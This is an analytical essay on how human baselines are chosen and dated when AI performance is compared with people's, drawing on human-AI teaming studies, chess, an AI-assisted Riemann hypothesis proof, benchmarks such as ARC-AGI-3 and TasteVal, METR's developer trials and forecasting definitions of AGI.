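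The losses were in tasks where people make decisions, and the gains were greater in tasks where they create something. The result also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the combination 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, takes the first case as a warning that people who do a task badly also supervise it badly, because they can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

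An invented example shows why this gets worse as AI improves. An AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a person reviews its answers. She corrects four of its ten errors, which is quite good, but also replaces nine correct answers with wrong ones, so the pair scores 85. If the AI answers 99 correctly, she can fix only one error but could still spoil any of the 99 correct answers.

An AI can surpass aided humans if the comparison uses what people actually do with the AI, instead of assuming ideal use, under which no system can pass. But this makes the test far too easy to identify superintelligence, since a fake-review detector that is wrong more than a quarter of the time passed it.

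The experiments in the meta-analysis are old by the standards of AI, and today's models are much better both at the tasks and at explaining their answers. Newer results are mixed. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* covers more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups containing both doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because doctors and models make different kinds of errors. The researchers pooled the answers, which is easier than having one doctor decide when to overrule a machine. The doctors also had no real patients, so the study doesn't show what happens in a clinic.

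Other research suggests that how people use the AI matters a great deal. *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of creative work in which language models helped non-experts when the models commented on their drafts, but harmed experts' work when the models wrote the draft. It also cites evidence that a more accurate AI can make a team perform worse if people find it harder to predict when the AI will fail.

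### How long humans kept helping in chess

Chess shows what may happen over a longer period. Erler and Müller count Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as a narrow superintelligence, meaning a system that vastly surpasses humans in one domain. "Vastly" overstates Deep Blue's lead, since it won the six-game match by a single point. For years afterwards, people could still improve on what chess computers did alone.

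In freestyle chess, players may use any program, database or human adviser. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a freestyle tournament in 2005, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov wrote that he thought the amateurs won because they were good at making their programs examine the right positions deeply. He also wrote that Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

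It is hard to say when humans stopped adding anything to the play of chess programs. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 freestyle event, teams of humans and computers won 53 games and computers alone won 42. Without the number of games each side played, these totals are little evidence of a human advantage. Correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, continues today, and nearly all games at the top level are drawn. The draws could mean either that humans no longer contribute anything there or that good programs already play so well that there is nothing left to improve, as in tic-tac-toe.

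In chess, at least eight years, and possibly twenty, passed between when a machine beat the best unaided human and when the best human could no longer improve on the machine. The gap could be much shorter for today's AI, which improves faster than chess programs did, but forecasters still have to specify which date they mean.

### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had checked that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved this statement, and that the proof was valid. None of these checks concerned who found the proof, although the communities congratulated Alpöge.

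He says the ideas came from both him and Claude. He had been trying to combine two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the real setting that resembled it. Then, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He expects one of Claude's suggestions to astonish mathematicians. The argument repeats a step called a theta lift, which carries information from one family of highly symmetrical functions to another, and Claude suggested a chain of √X such steps for a sum of length X.

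Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that Alpöge and Claude solved the problem together and that current AI could not have done it alone. He points to months of guidance by an exceptional mathematician. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says more cautiously that the result "seems to have required" human expertise, unlike other recent ones. According to Torres, the magazine's Konstantin Kakaes had already contrasted Alpöge's months of guided work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

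But the AI may not have needed the human's guidance. If it could have found the proof alone in another month, the record would be the same.

The nearest thing to a comparison is an attempt in August 2026, when someone asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. It failed, but Anthropic reports that it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where they all would if the hypothesis is true, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. So Claude and Alpöge succeeded together after humans without AI and Claude without Alpöge had failed.

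This favours Marcus's view, but the conditions were not equal. Alpöge's timeline of the work begins with an OpenAI result announced on 6 October, which Claude could not have used in August. He may also have had a better version of Claude. Nobody has given the same system to a less talented mathematician, which would show how much of the guidance had to come from someone like Alpöge.

Whether the proof passes a test therefore depends on the wording. Three forecasting questions about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that include the Riemann hypothesis, treat human help differently:

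| Wording | Forecast | Does the Riemann proof count? |
|---|---|---|
| AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" a problem | Median expert in 2025: 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Yes |
| The next problem will be "solved by AI" | 38% in November 2025 | Unclear how much human help is allowed, and another problem fell first |
| AI "operating independently" solves one and a peer-reviewed journal publishes it | Median in June 2026: December 2035 | No, because Alpöge guided it and no journal has published it |

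The first question comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, and 277 experts answered in August and September 2025 (LEAP, 2025). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found wide disagreement about 2040, with a quarter of experts giving figures below 30% and another quarter above 81%. The 2030 figure appears in a summary by the writer Bazir. The other two questions are on Metaculus. The second is *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), and the third is *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024).

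LEAP's wording is the easiest to satisfy, because it covers both an AI that did everything and one that helped a human. Even so, the median expert thought success by 2030 unlikely, and it happened roughly a year after the survey. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came first, in September 2026, and Williams recounts that forecasters still expected a pause after it. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. So the experts expected success too late for reasons unrelated to how much help the AI had.

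Because LEAP's wording is lenient, we can learn little from a "yes" about whether AI can replace mathematicians. The stricter question is more informative on that point, but its journal requirement adds a delay unrelated to ability. Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, reports that the institute offering the prize still listed the problem as unsolved hours after the announcement because its assessment takes time.

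Bylines would be an even worse guide. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI signs its AI-generated mathematics as a company, Anthropic lists Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still names its human researchers. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which calls for authorship to stay with humans. A question that relied on bylines could have different answers for identical work from the three companies.

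### Testing the pair directly

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how well humans and AI work together. The evaluator asks how much more a person achieves with the AI, rather than whether the AI can do the task in the person's place. The proposal builds on work by the economists Haupt and Brynjolfsson, who call such tests "centaur evaluations", after the chess players' name for a human with a computer.

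Their main argument is that companies build what benchmarks reward, and benchmarks that pit AI against people reward replacing people. A test of people and AI working together would also reward AI for asking useful questions, admitting uncertainty and helping the person learn. Some questions are already about such teams. To test whether AI helps someone build a biological weapon, for example, evaluators have to consider the person as well as the model.

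The obvious objection is that tests with people are expensive and slow. Researchers have to recruit participants and get ethical approval, whereas a fixed set of questions can produce a score overnight. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and propose three levels of testing: cheap tests of the AI alone for basic screening, simulated users for quick comparisons, and real people for systems close to release. They admit that simulated users probably show less bias and tiredness than real ones. Shared testing platforms and crowdsourcing could also spread the cost.

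For long-range forecasts, the cost is probably higher than that plan suggests. The result depends on who the people are and how well they know the AI, so a score from 2026 can't simply be reused with the models of 2030, and someone has to recruit a new group each time. The method also doesn't work well for a single great achievement, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, because there is no equivalent problem to give to a control group.

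But centaur evaluations can measure how much a person adds to an AI's performance, which other tests miss. If researchers give the same tasks to people alone, the AI alone and the two together, they can subtract the AI's score from the joint score to get this figure, which is missing from the history of chess.

### "No human can" tests that survive

Tests based on speed, memory or the amount of work stay valid only if they include time and cost. The claim "No human can formalise this theorem" is false or soon will be, because a human can ask Claude to do it. People can check the claim "No human team without AI can do it in eleven days", and better tools won't make it false. But this claim is about efficiency, and a system could satisfy it without any new ideas.

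Famous unsolved problems can still test insight if the question specifies in advance what humans may contribute. It could require that people supply only the statement of the problem and that the developer publish the full record of prompts. The Riemann proof would fail under that rule, while a proof from a single prompt would pass. Each problem can be used only once, because later systems may have read the published solution. Naming several problems is also better than naming one, since a single problem may turn out to be unusually easy for AI.

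Tests that let people use the AI under test can still work if they measure whether people can improve on its answers. No AI can beat a person who makes the best use of it, but an AI could become so good that no person can improve on its answers, in which case *h* would equal *a* in the notation above. This standard needs no fixed date or ban on tools, because people may use whatever they like.

A perfect tic-tac-toe program and a pocket calculator both meet this standard, so meeting it means little unless the tasks leave plenty of room for improvement. One mathematician who can't improve on a proof is also poor evidence that nobody can, and a large group of experts would be a harder test. Still, the standard gives a clear result for November 2026. If Marcus is right that Claude needed Alpöge, AI had not yet met it in mathematics when it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

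## Choosing the humans, their tools and their time

Most comparisons need a measured human score, so someone has to recruit people and test them. Small decisions at this stage can change the winner even if the AI and the questions stay the same.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 people online on 960 questions about images, drawn from ten visual question answering benchmarks. In the hardest condition, people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, and they answered 67% correctly. In the easiest, they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, and they answered 81% correctly. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people in the hardest condition, but only six beat them in the easiest. The same 100 people took part in both conditions, so seven models went from better than humans to worse than humans because of the viewing conditions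 alone.

### Members of the public

For claims about general intelligence, the general public is the natural comparison. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of a US high-school degree. The framework is meant to show how systems will cope with real situations, which often require knowledge that people gain by growing up and going to school. People and AI would take the same tests of ten mental faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, with the same instructions, answer format and external tools. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people that the system beats on each faculty.

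Unlike a single verdict, a profile lets readers apply their own threshold. But a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties is more exceptional than it sounds. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 (½¹⁰) would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the true share is higher, but it is surely far below half.

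The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports tests of 486 members of the public with no special training, who played unfamiliar games without instructions at a test centre in San Francisco. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, with a limit of 30 minutes, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level.

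The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody solved each one. A game that eight out of ten people failed to solve could still qualify, although six or more people solved many of the games. Pay also affected the results. Some participants rushed through the games and gave up on the hard ones, apparently because they had misunderstood the bonus, and the foundation excluded their sessions. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to measure ability, but it makes the baseline somewhat higher than the public's real performance.

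### Experts and panels

A representative sample is useless for a skill that few people have. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and learn from the results. For comparison, they recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each researcher to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before starting. At least two researchers attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the human baseline for that task.

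People and models worked under the same limits, 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours in total. Both described their experiments to the same AI coding agent, which ran them and reported back. The experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Giving them AI help with everything except the skill being tested is a good way to isolate that skill, but people don't usually work that way.

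The experts also had to get used to the arrangement. A monitor rejected experiment descriptions that were too vague to carry out: 5.6 per human attempt, compared with 0.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Rejections did not use up chip time, and the experts had far fewer of them towards the end. Even so, the same people may set a lower baseline in their first week with a new tool than after a month.

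A human baseline can also come from a group. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers judged which of two AI safety research proposals was better, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. On the benchmark's 92 pairs, the estimated agreement among humans was 77%, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60%. The model answered without any such discussion, so part of the gap may come from comparing one judge with a panel. The scoring also rules out a superhuman result, because the researchers' preference counts as the right answer and a model with better judgement would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

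### The best attempt and the median attempt

"Better than the best human" depends on how many humans took the test. If *n* people come at random from some group, the best of them will on average outperform a share of the group equal to

n / (n + 1).

On average, the best of two randomly chosen people outperforms 67% of the group they were drawn from. The figure rises to 75% with three people, 91% with ten and 99.9% with a thousand. TasteVal has an average of three experts per task, so its best attempt probably represents a good expert, not an outstanding one. When a task has three experts, there is a one-in-eight chance that all of them are below the median for such experts. An AI company could therefore make it easier to claim a victory over the best human by recruiting fewer people.

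In the most demanding profile that Burnell and colleagues describe, a system reaches the 99th percentile on every faculty. They write that beating the highest score in the human sample would be a somewhat stronger test, but that it is hard to say how uncertain a maximum is.

In TasteVal, the best model, Opus 5.5, used its experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the interval by resampling the tasks and the models' runs but not the experts' results, so it leaves out the uncertainty from which experts they recruited. With three experts per task, that uncertainty could be large. The size of the lead also depends on the measure, since Opus 5.5's final results, regardless of how quickly it reached them, were only 1.14 times as good as the experts'.

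ARC-AGI-3 uses a median instead, which one exceptional player can't change much. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took and uses the middle person's count, or the higher count of the middle two. Because this leaves out people who didn't complete the level, the baseline on hard levels comes from someone well above the median of everyone who tried. If only four of ten people complete a level, for example, the baseline is the third-best player out of ten.

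The choice has a large effect because of how the benchmark scores each level. If the human baseline is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the level score is

(h / a)²,

with a cap for AIs that do better than the baseline. Suppose the median player takes 14 actions, the best player takes 10 and the AI takes 14. Against the median player the AI scores 100%, but against the best player it scores 51%.

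### Tools and answer formats

People can score badly for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. The V* benchmark tests whether small details can be found in large, high-resolution images, and its published human accuracy is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues measured only 61% on a sample of its questions, even when people had unlimited time and knew the question in advance. Participants saw each image at a fixed size and could not zoom in, so they may have been unable to see some of the details. For such benchmarks, Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

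The number of answer options also affects scores. Most of the study's questions had two options. On a subset, restoring the original two to five options lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points and the models' accuracy by 18 to 26 points. A human score on two-option questions is therefore not a valid baseline for a model that chose among five.

Mismatched conditions can also make a model look worse. In one experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the model on four of their tasks, because real research rarely comes with a clear score. The efficiency of the earlier model Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The experts, though, could see the scoring method and would presumably have done worse without it too. The drop shows how much the model depends on clear feedback, but the lower figure is little evidence of whether the model beats experts who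 also lack that feedback.

### The machine's conditions

An AI's score also depends on the software around the model, often called a harness, which controls what information the model retains and which tools it can use. ARC Prize reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories.

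The earlier finding that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels also comes from the adapted harness.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to distrust the higher score. There is a precedent for this worry in the foundation's early tests, where a harness researchers had built by hand for ARC-AGI-3 raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% score came from the people who built the harness.

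The features of OpenAI's adapted harness, by contrast, are meant for any long task. The Decoder reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% with the official harness of the time, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model, while ARC Prize defended a standard setup as the fair way to compare companies.

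Both are right, but about different comparisons. It makes sense to give models from several companies the same interface when ranking them. For comparing a model with people, the adapted harness seems closer to fair, because the human players could remember their reasoning between moves. The match isn't exact, since the players had no scratch pad. In a further experiment, Astra could also write and run code, which no human player could do, and ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

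Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't reveal how the parts work and users get the whole system. They admit that a model would then seem more intelligent when its harness improves, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

### What each side costs

Humans and AI given the same time limit can still differ greatly in cost. In TasteVal, an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary at $119 an hour, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the cost of one expert attempt, Jaffe and Sherburn could have run the model 32 times and kept the best result, so a comparison with equal budgets would favour the AI even more.

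On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the AI cost more than the people. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for a set of 55 games, or about $342 per game. A human attempt cost about $13 before bonuses, and paying all ten people who tried a game cost less than $180, including bonuses. Astra used fewer actions than the median player, but it does not meet a definition that requires machines to be both better and cheaper than people.

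### Timing people to measure tasks

METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the human completion time at which an AI's success rate falls to a set level, such as 50%. An AI that succeeds on half of the tasks that take people four hours has a 50% time horizon of about four hours.

Human completion times are comparable across tasks only if the people timed are similarly skilled. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo writes that, if he understands METR's method correctly, the people who did the longer tasks tended to be more skilled. Suppose a task takes an average engineer 16 hours and an excellent one 8. If only the excellent engineer does it, it counts as an 8-hour task, and an AI that completes it gets credit for 8 hours of work instead of 16. Progress on long tasks would then look slower than it is. Kokotajlo guesses that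 this and another flaw in the method make little difference in practice, but he would like benchmark makers to publish the skill levels of the people they time.

Cost is the bigger obstacle. At TasteVal's rate of $119 an hour, one person's attempt at a 2,000-hour task (roughly a working year) would cost $238,000 in salary alone, and METR would need several people and many tasks. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would basically have to give up measuring time horizons by 2027.

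### When people won't work without AI

Many baselines depend on people who work without AI, and these people are becoming harder to find. METR discovered this while measuring how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. Its first trial, in the first half of 2025, found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Fortune reported that 16 developers took part, and one of them, Domenic, says the trial included 246 tasks.

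METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. The original developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, though both confidence intervals include no effect. But METR (2026) considers these results unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

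In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that each take five hours without AI. With AI, six still take five hours and four take only one. If she submits all ten, AI reduces the total from 50 hours to 34, a saving of 32%. If she holds back the four that AI speeds up, because she would hate to do them by hand, the measured saving is zero. Because of this kind of selection, METR thinks its figures probably understate how much AI helps.

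METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have contributed, although it puts more blame on the developers' higher expectations of AI. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Money does seem to help. TasteVal's experts worked for a median of 67 hours without AI help on their research decisions, but there were only 24 of them, and they still had an AI to write their code.

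Unaided baselines are biased by which programmers still agree to work without AI. Those who agree may be unusually good at coding by hand, or may simply distrust AI. If they are unusually good, the baseline is too high and AI looks less impressive than it would against a typical programmer. This bias is hard to correct because there are no scores for the people who refuse.

Programmers may also be getting worse at working without AI. METR's trials can't show whether they are, because they compare the same developers' times with and without AI. The measured speedup would rise if the tools improved or if the developers became slower without them. To separate the two, researchers would have to give unaided people the same tasks every few years. Reluctance to work without AI isn't evidence of lost skill either. One developer compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking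 an Uber, but someone in that position could presumably still do the work unaided.

Even measuring how long a task takes has become difficult. Some developers in the second trial started an AI agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, so they could not easily say how long each had taken.

### What published baselines leave out

Readers usually can't check any of these choices, even if the researchers tested people carefully, because the papers leave out the details. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks for visual question answering. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one gave a time limit for the people taking the test, and only one gave the screen resolution.

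*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a better standard for what AI developers should publish about tests of their models' knowledge of chemistry and biology. Under this standard, developers who use a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard, which covers much more than baselines. The companies reported many details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

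### A baseline for translating contracts

The contract translation task described at the start could have a baseline like the one below. The details are invented, and choosing the date raises its own problems.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Translate five 20-page supply contracts from French into English |
| People | 20 professional legal translators with at least five years' experience |
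| Recruitment | A random draw from a professional association, with the number who declined and their reasons |
| Pay | $1,500 per contract, their usual fee |
| Tools | Dictionaries and their own terminology databases, but no AI, including machine translation |
| Time | Three working days per contract |
| The AI's conditions | A named model and harness, the same instructions, one attempt, and at most $1,500 and three days per contract |
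| Scoring | Two lawyers count the errors that would change a party's obligations, without knowing who translated what |
| Human result | The median translator's total errors, published with all 20 totals |
| Date | November 2026 |

The translators' fees alone would come to $150,000. Three translators would cost only $22,500, but replacing one of them could easily change the median and perhaps the verdict.

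## Choosing the date of the human baseline

Suppose that in 2030 someone wants to know whether a new AI system translates contracts better than people do. The invented baseline above would be four years old by then, and translators would probably have better software. There are three human baselines to choose from:

- A frozen baseline is human performance as it stood at a named date, kept unchanged afterwards. The system has to beat the translators' result from November 2026.
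- A rolling baseline is human performance at the moment of comparison, with the tools then in use. The system has to beat translators who use the software of 2030.
- A lagged baseline is human performance with the tools of a set time earlier. With a lag of one year, the system has to beat translators who use the software of 2029.

H(t) is what people can do with the tools of year t. The frozen baseline is H(t₀) for a fixed year t₀, the rolling baseline is H(t), and the lagged baseline is H(t − L), where L is the lag in years.

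A frozen baseline shows whether AI can do what people could do at a known date. Once it can, later improvements in people's tools don't change the answer. A rolling baseline shows whether AI outperforms people working now, which is closer to what an employer wants to know. A lagged baseline shows whether AI outperforms people who haven't yet adopted the latest tools, a group that includes many people at any given time.

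A lag also avoids most of the copying problem, because a person with year-old tools can only copy year-old AI. A new system beats her if it improves on last year's AI by more than she does.

A frozen baseline takes the least work, because researchers measure people only once. A rolling baseline needs new participants for every comparison. For a lagged baseline, researchers can either reuse last year's results or test people now with year-old software. The two methods may give different results, because people may have become more skilled in the meantime. The second method may also be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the old model.

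### How far apart the crossing dates can be

Suppose people produce 100 units of some kind of work a year, and better tools raise this by 20% a year. An AI produces 50 units, and its output grows by 50% a year.

| Year | AI | Frozen baseline | One-year-lagged baseline | Rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| 1 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| 2 | 113 | 100 | 120 | 144 |
| 3 | 169 | 100 | 144 | 173 |
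| 4 | 253 | 100 | 173 | 207 |

The AI passes the frozen baseline after 1.7 years, the lagged one after 2.3 and the rolling one after 3.1.

To derive these dates, let H and A be the starting outputs of the people and the AI, and write the growth rates in logarithmic form. For the people, g = ln 1.2 = 0.182, and for the AI, a = ln 1.5 = 0.405. After t years the AI produces A·e^(at), and the baseline with lag L stands at H·e^(g(t − L)). The AI catches up when the two are equal:

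A·e^(at) = H·e^(g(t − L)).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln A + at = ln H + gt − gL, and solving for t gives

t = (ln(H/A) − gL) / (a − g).

The rolling baseline has no lag (L = 0), so t = 0.693/0.223 = 3.1 years. With a lag of one year, t = (0.693 − 0.182)/0.223 = 2.3 years. The frozen baseline doesn't grow (g = 0), so t = 0.693/0.405 = 1.7 years.

Each extra year of lag brings the crossing forward by g/(a − g) years, or about ten months here. With a lag of four years, the AI is already ahead at the start, because people produced only 48 units four years earlier. A definition that refers to "recent" human tools without giving the lag therefore does not determine the crossing date.

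The crossing date for a rolling baseline also depends heavily on how quickly human tools improve:

| Yearly growth in human output | Frozen | One-year lag | Rolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 3.1 years |
| 35% | 1.7 years | 3.7 years | 6.6 years |
| 45% | 1.7 years | 9.5 years | 20.4 years |
| 50% | 1.7 years | Never | Never |

In the last row, people improve as fast as the AI, so a − g is zero and the AI's output stays at half of theirs forever. A one-year lag in the human baseline raises this only to three quarters. Such growth is plausible when people use AI as a tool, because each improvement in the AI also helps them.

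Real growth rates won't stay constant for twenty years, so the long waits in the table are not predictions. But they show why forecasts against a rolling baseline are so uncertain. A forecast against a frozen baseline only has to predict AI progress, while a rolling baseline requires predicting human progress as well. When the two rates are close, a small error in either can shift the predicted crossing date by a decade.

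### Four dated definitions

Forecasting definitions that mention a date usually freeze the human side, but they differ in how much of it they freeze.

The Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) defined superintelligence as an AI that can do "any task humans can perform in 2021" at least as well as the best humans in each domain. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported on a 2019 survey in which AI researchers predicted when machines would outdo "the median human paid to do that task in 2019". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the full definition of AGI used for its LEAP panel, which defines human ability "based on 2025 performance". The AI Futures Project forecasts an Automated Coder, which "if dropped into present day" would be as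 productive on its own as an AI company's human coders working without AI.

| Definition | Humans to match or beat | Date of their performance | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence (casens) | The best in each domain | Probably 2021 | Anything humans could do in 2021, including sport and cooking |
| Human-level machine intelligence (Zhang and colleagues) | The median person paid to do the task | 2019 | More than 90% of the tasks in O*NET, a database of what occupations involve |
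| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Professionals at the 90th percentile | 2025 | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | The company's coders, without AI | "Present day" | All coding at a leading AI company |

In the Metaculus wording, "in 2021" clearly applies to the tasks, but it is less clear whether it also applies to the best humans. This could matter if the champions of 2035 play better than those of 2021. One of the examples, making discoveries that could win "2021 Nobel prizes", suggests that the human standard is also fixed at 2021.

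The AI has up to seven days to learn or invent an ability, and it can use the internet and the computing power available to other AIs of its time. This is reasonable because the point is to compare a new machine with the people of 2021. But the tasks include professional sport, for which the AI may design robots. An AI that could design a winning football robot in an hour might still fail because no factory could build it within a week.

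The median forecast on casens' question was 42.2 months after weak AGI in November 2024 and 32.6 months in October 2025.

### Dates that disappear from summaries

A reader can easily miss the date in a definition. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues describe human-level machine intelligence as the ability to do nearly everything that humans can do "currently". A reader in 2026 may take this to mean the humans of 2026. The definition in the main text has no date, and only the full question in the appendix includes "in 2019". A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's article describes AGI as AI that beats "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, which omits the year 2025 and replaces the 90th percentile with the best performance.

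Respondents may not pay much attention to the date either. In 2016, researchers answered the older, undated "every task" question, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2058. The dated question of 2019 was easier to satisfy, because it required only 90% of tasks and a median worker and did not mention cost. Yet the new forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060.

That comparison is weak because three years had passed and mostly different people answered. Zhang and colleagues also put the old question to 49 people who had taken part in 2016. The group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change could be due to chance. Testing whether the date affects forecasts would require randomly assigning experts from one group to a dated or an undated wording.

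The 2019 survey also asked researchers to predict narrower milestones, such as when AI would routinely prove theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals today". The date can be necessary because, if AI makes such theorems easy to produce, the journals will probably become more selective, and a system whose papers they would have accepted in 2019 could have every paper rejected. Another milestone required AI to beat the best human team at a hacking contest, provided the team made no substantial use of AI. This restricts the team's tools but doesn't set a date, so the team can still improve by training or by writing better conventional software.

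### What LEAP's 2050 means

LEAP's experts answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and their median date for AGI was 2050. Superforecasters gave 2047. A panel would vote on whether AGI exists, and both dates are conditional on a majority agreeing before 2100 that it does. The median expert gave this an 80% chance.

The experts' forecasts therefore imply that the overall probability of AGI does not reach 50% until after 2050. For it to do so, the forecast that assumes success has to reach 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That forecast is 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so if the probability rises evenly between those years, it reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This date is approximate because the published figures are medians of separate answers.

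The definition fixes human performance at its 2025 level, but it is unclear about which year's human labor costs apply. The AI may cost at most five times as much as "equivalent human labor". Suppose a market analysis takes a professional ten hours in 2025 at $100 an hour, so the AI may cost up to $5,000. If better tools let a professional produce the same analysis in one hour by 2035, at the same hourly rate, the limit would be $500. An AI that costs $800 would therefore meet the limit based on 2025 costs but exceed the one based on 2035 costs.

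A frozen cost limit would be simpler to check and would fit the frozen performance standard, but a current limit is a better indicator of whether employers would buy the AI. Either would be defensible if the definition specified which one it used.

### Automated coders and faster programmers

"Present day" in the Automated Coder definition presumably means December 2025, when the definition appeared, but a reader in 2028 might take it to mean 2028. The two baselines probably differ only modestly, because the human coders work without AI and their other tools improve slowly.

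The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the same milestone without a date, as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In three months, Kokotajlo's median forecast for this had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

This forecast compares AI with programmers who have no AI, so it does not predict when programmers will become unnecessary. The project's figures suggest how much a rolling baseline would change the result. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes engineers at leading AI companies twice as fast at coding, and that the speedup will be 20-fold when an Automated Coder arrives. He expects the speedup minus one to double every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 would take about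 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

By definition, an Automated Coder that only just qualifies produces as much as the human coders without AI. If AI makes those coders 20 times as productive, people and AI together produce 20 times as much as the AI alone. Taken literally, this means that a company that fired its coders on the day the AI qualified would lose 95% of its coding output. It would choose that over giving up AI only because giving up AI would reduce output just as much.

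These figures are guesses, and Kokotajlo partly relies on surveys in which engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them. The full model gives a speedup of 32 instead of 20. Faster coding also doesn't speed up a whole research project as much, because the experiments still take time. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. If AI makes people many times more productive, it can match people working without it long before employers can manage without people who use it.

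### The task list needs a date too

Even with a fixed level of human performance, the result depends on which tasks count and how much each one counts.

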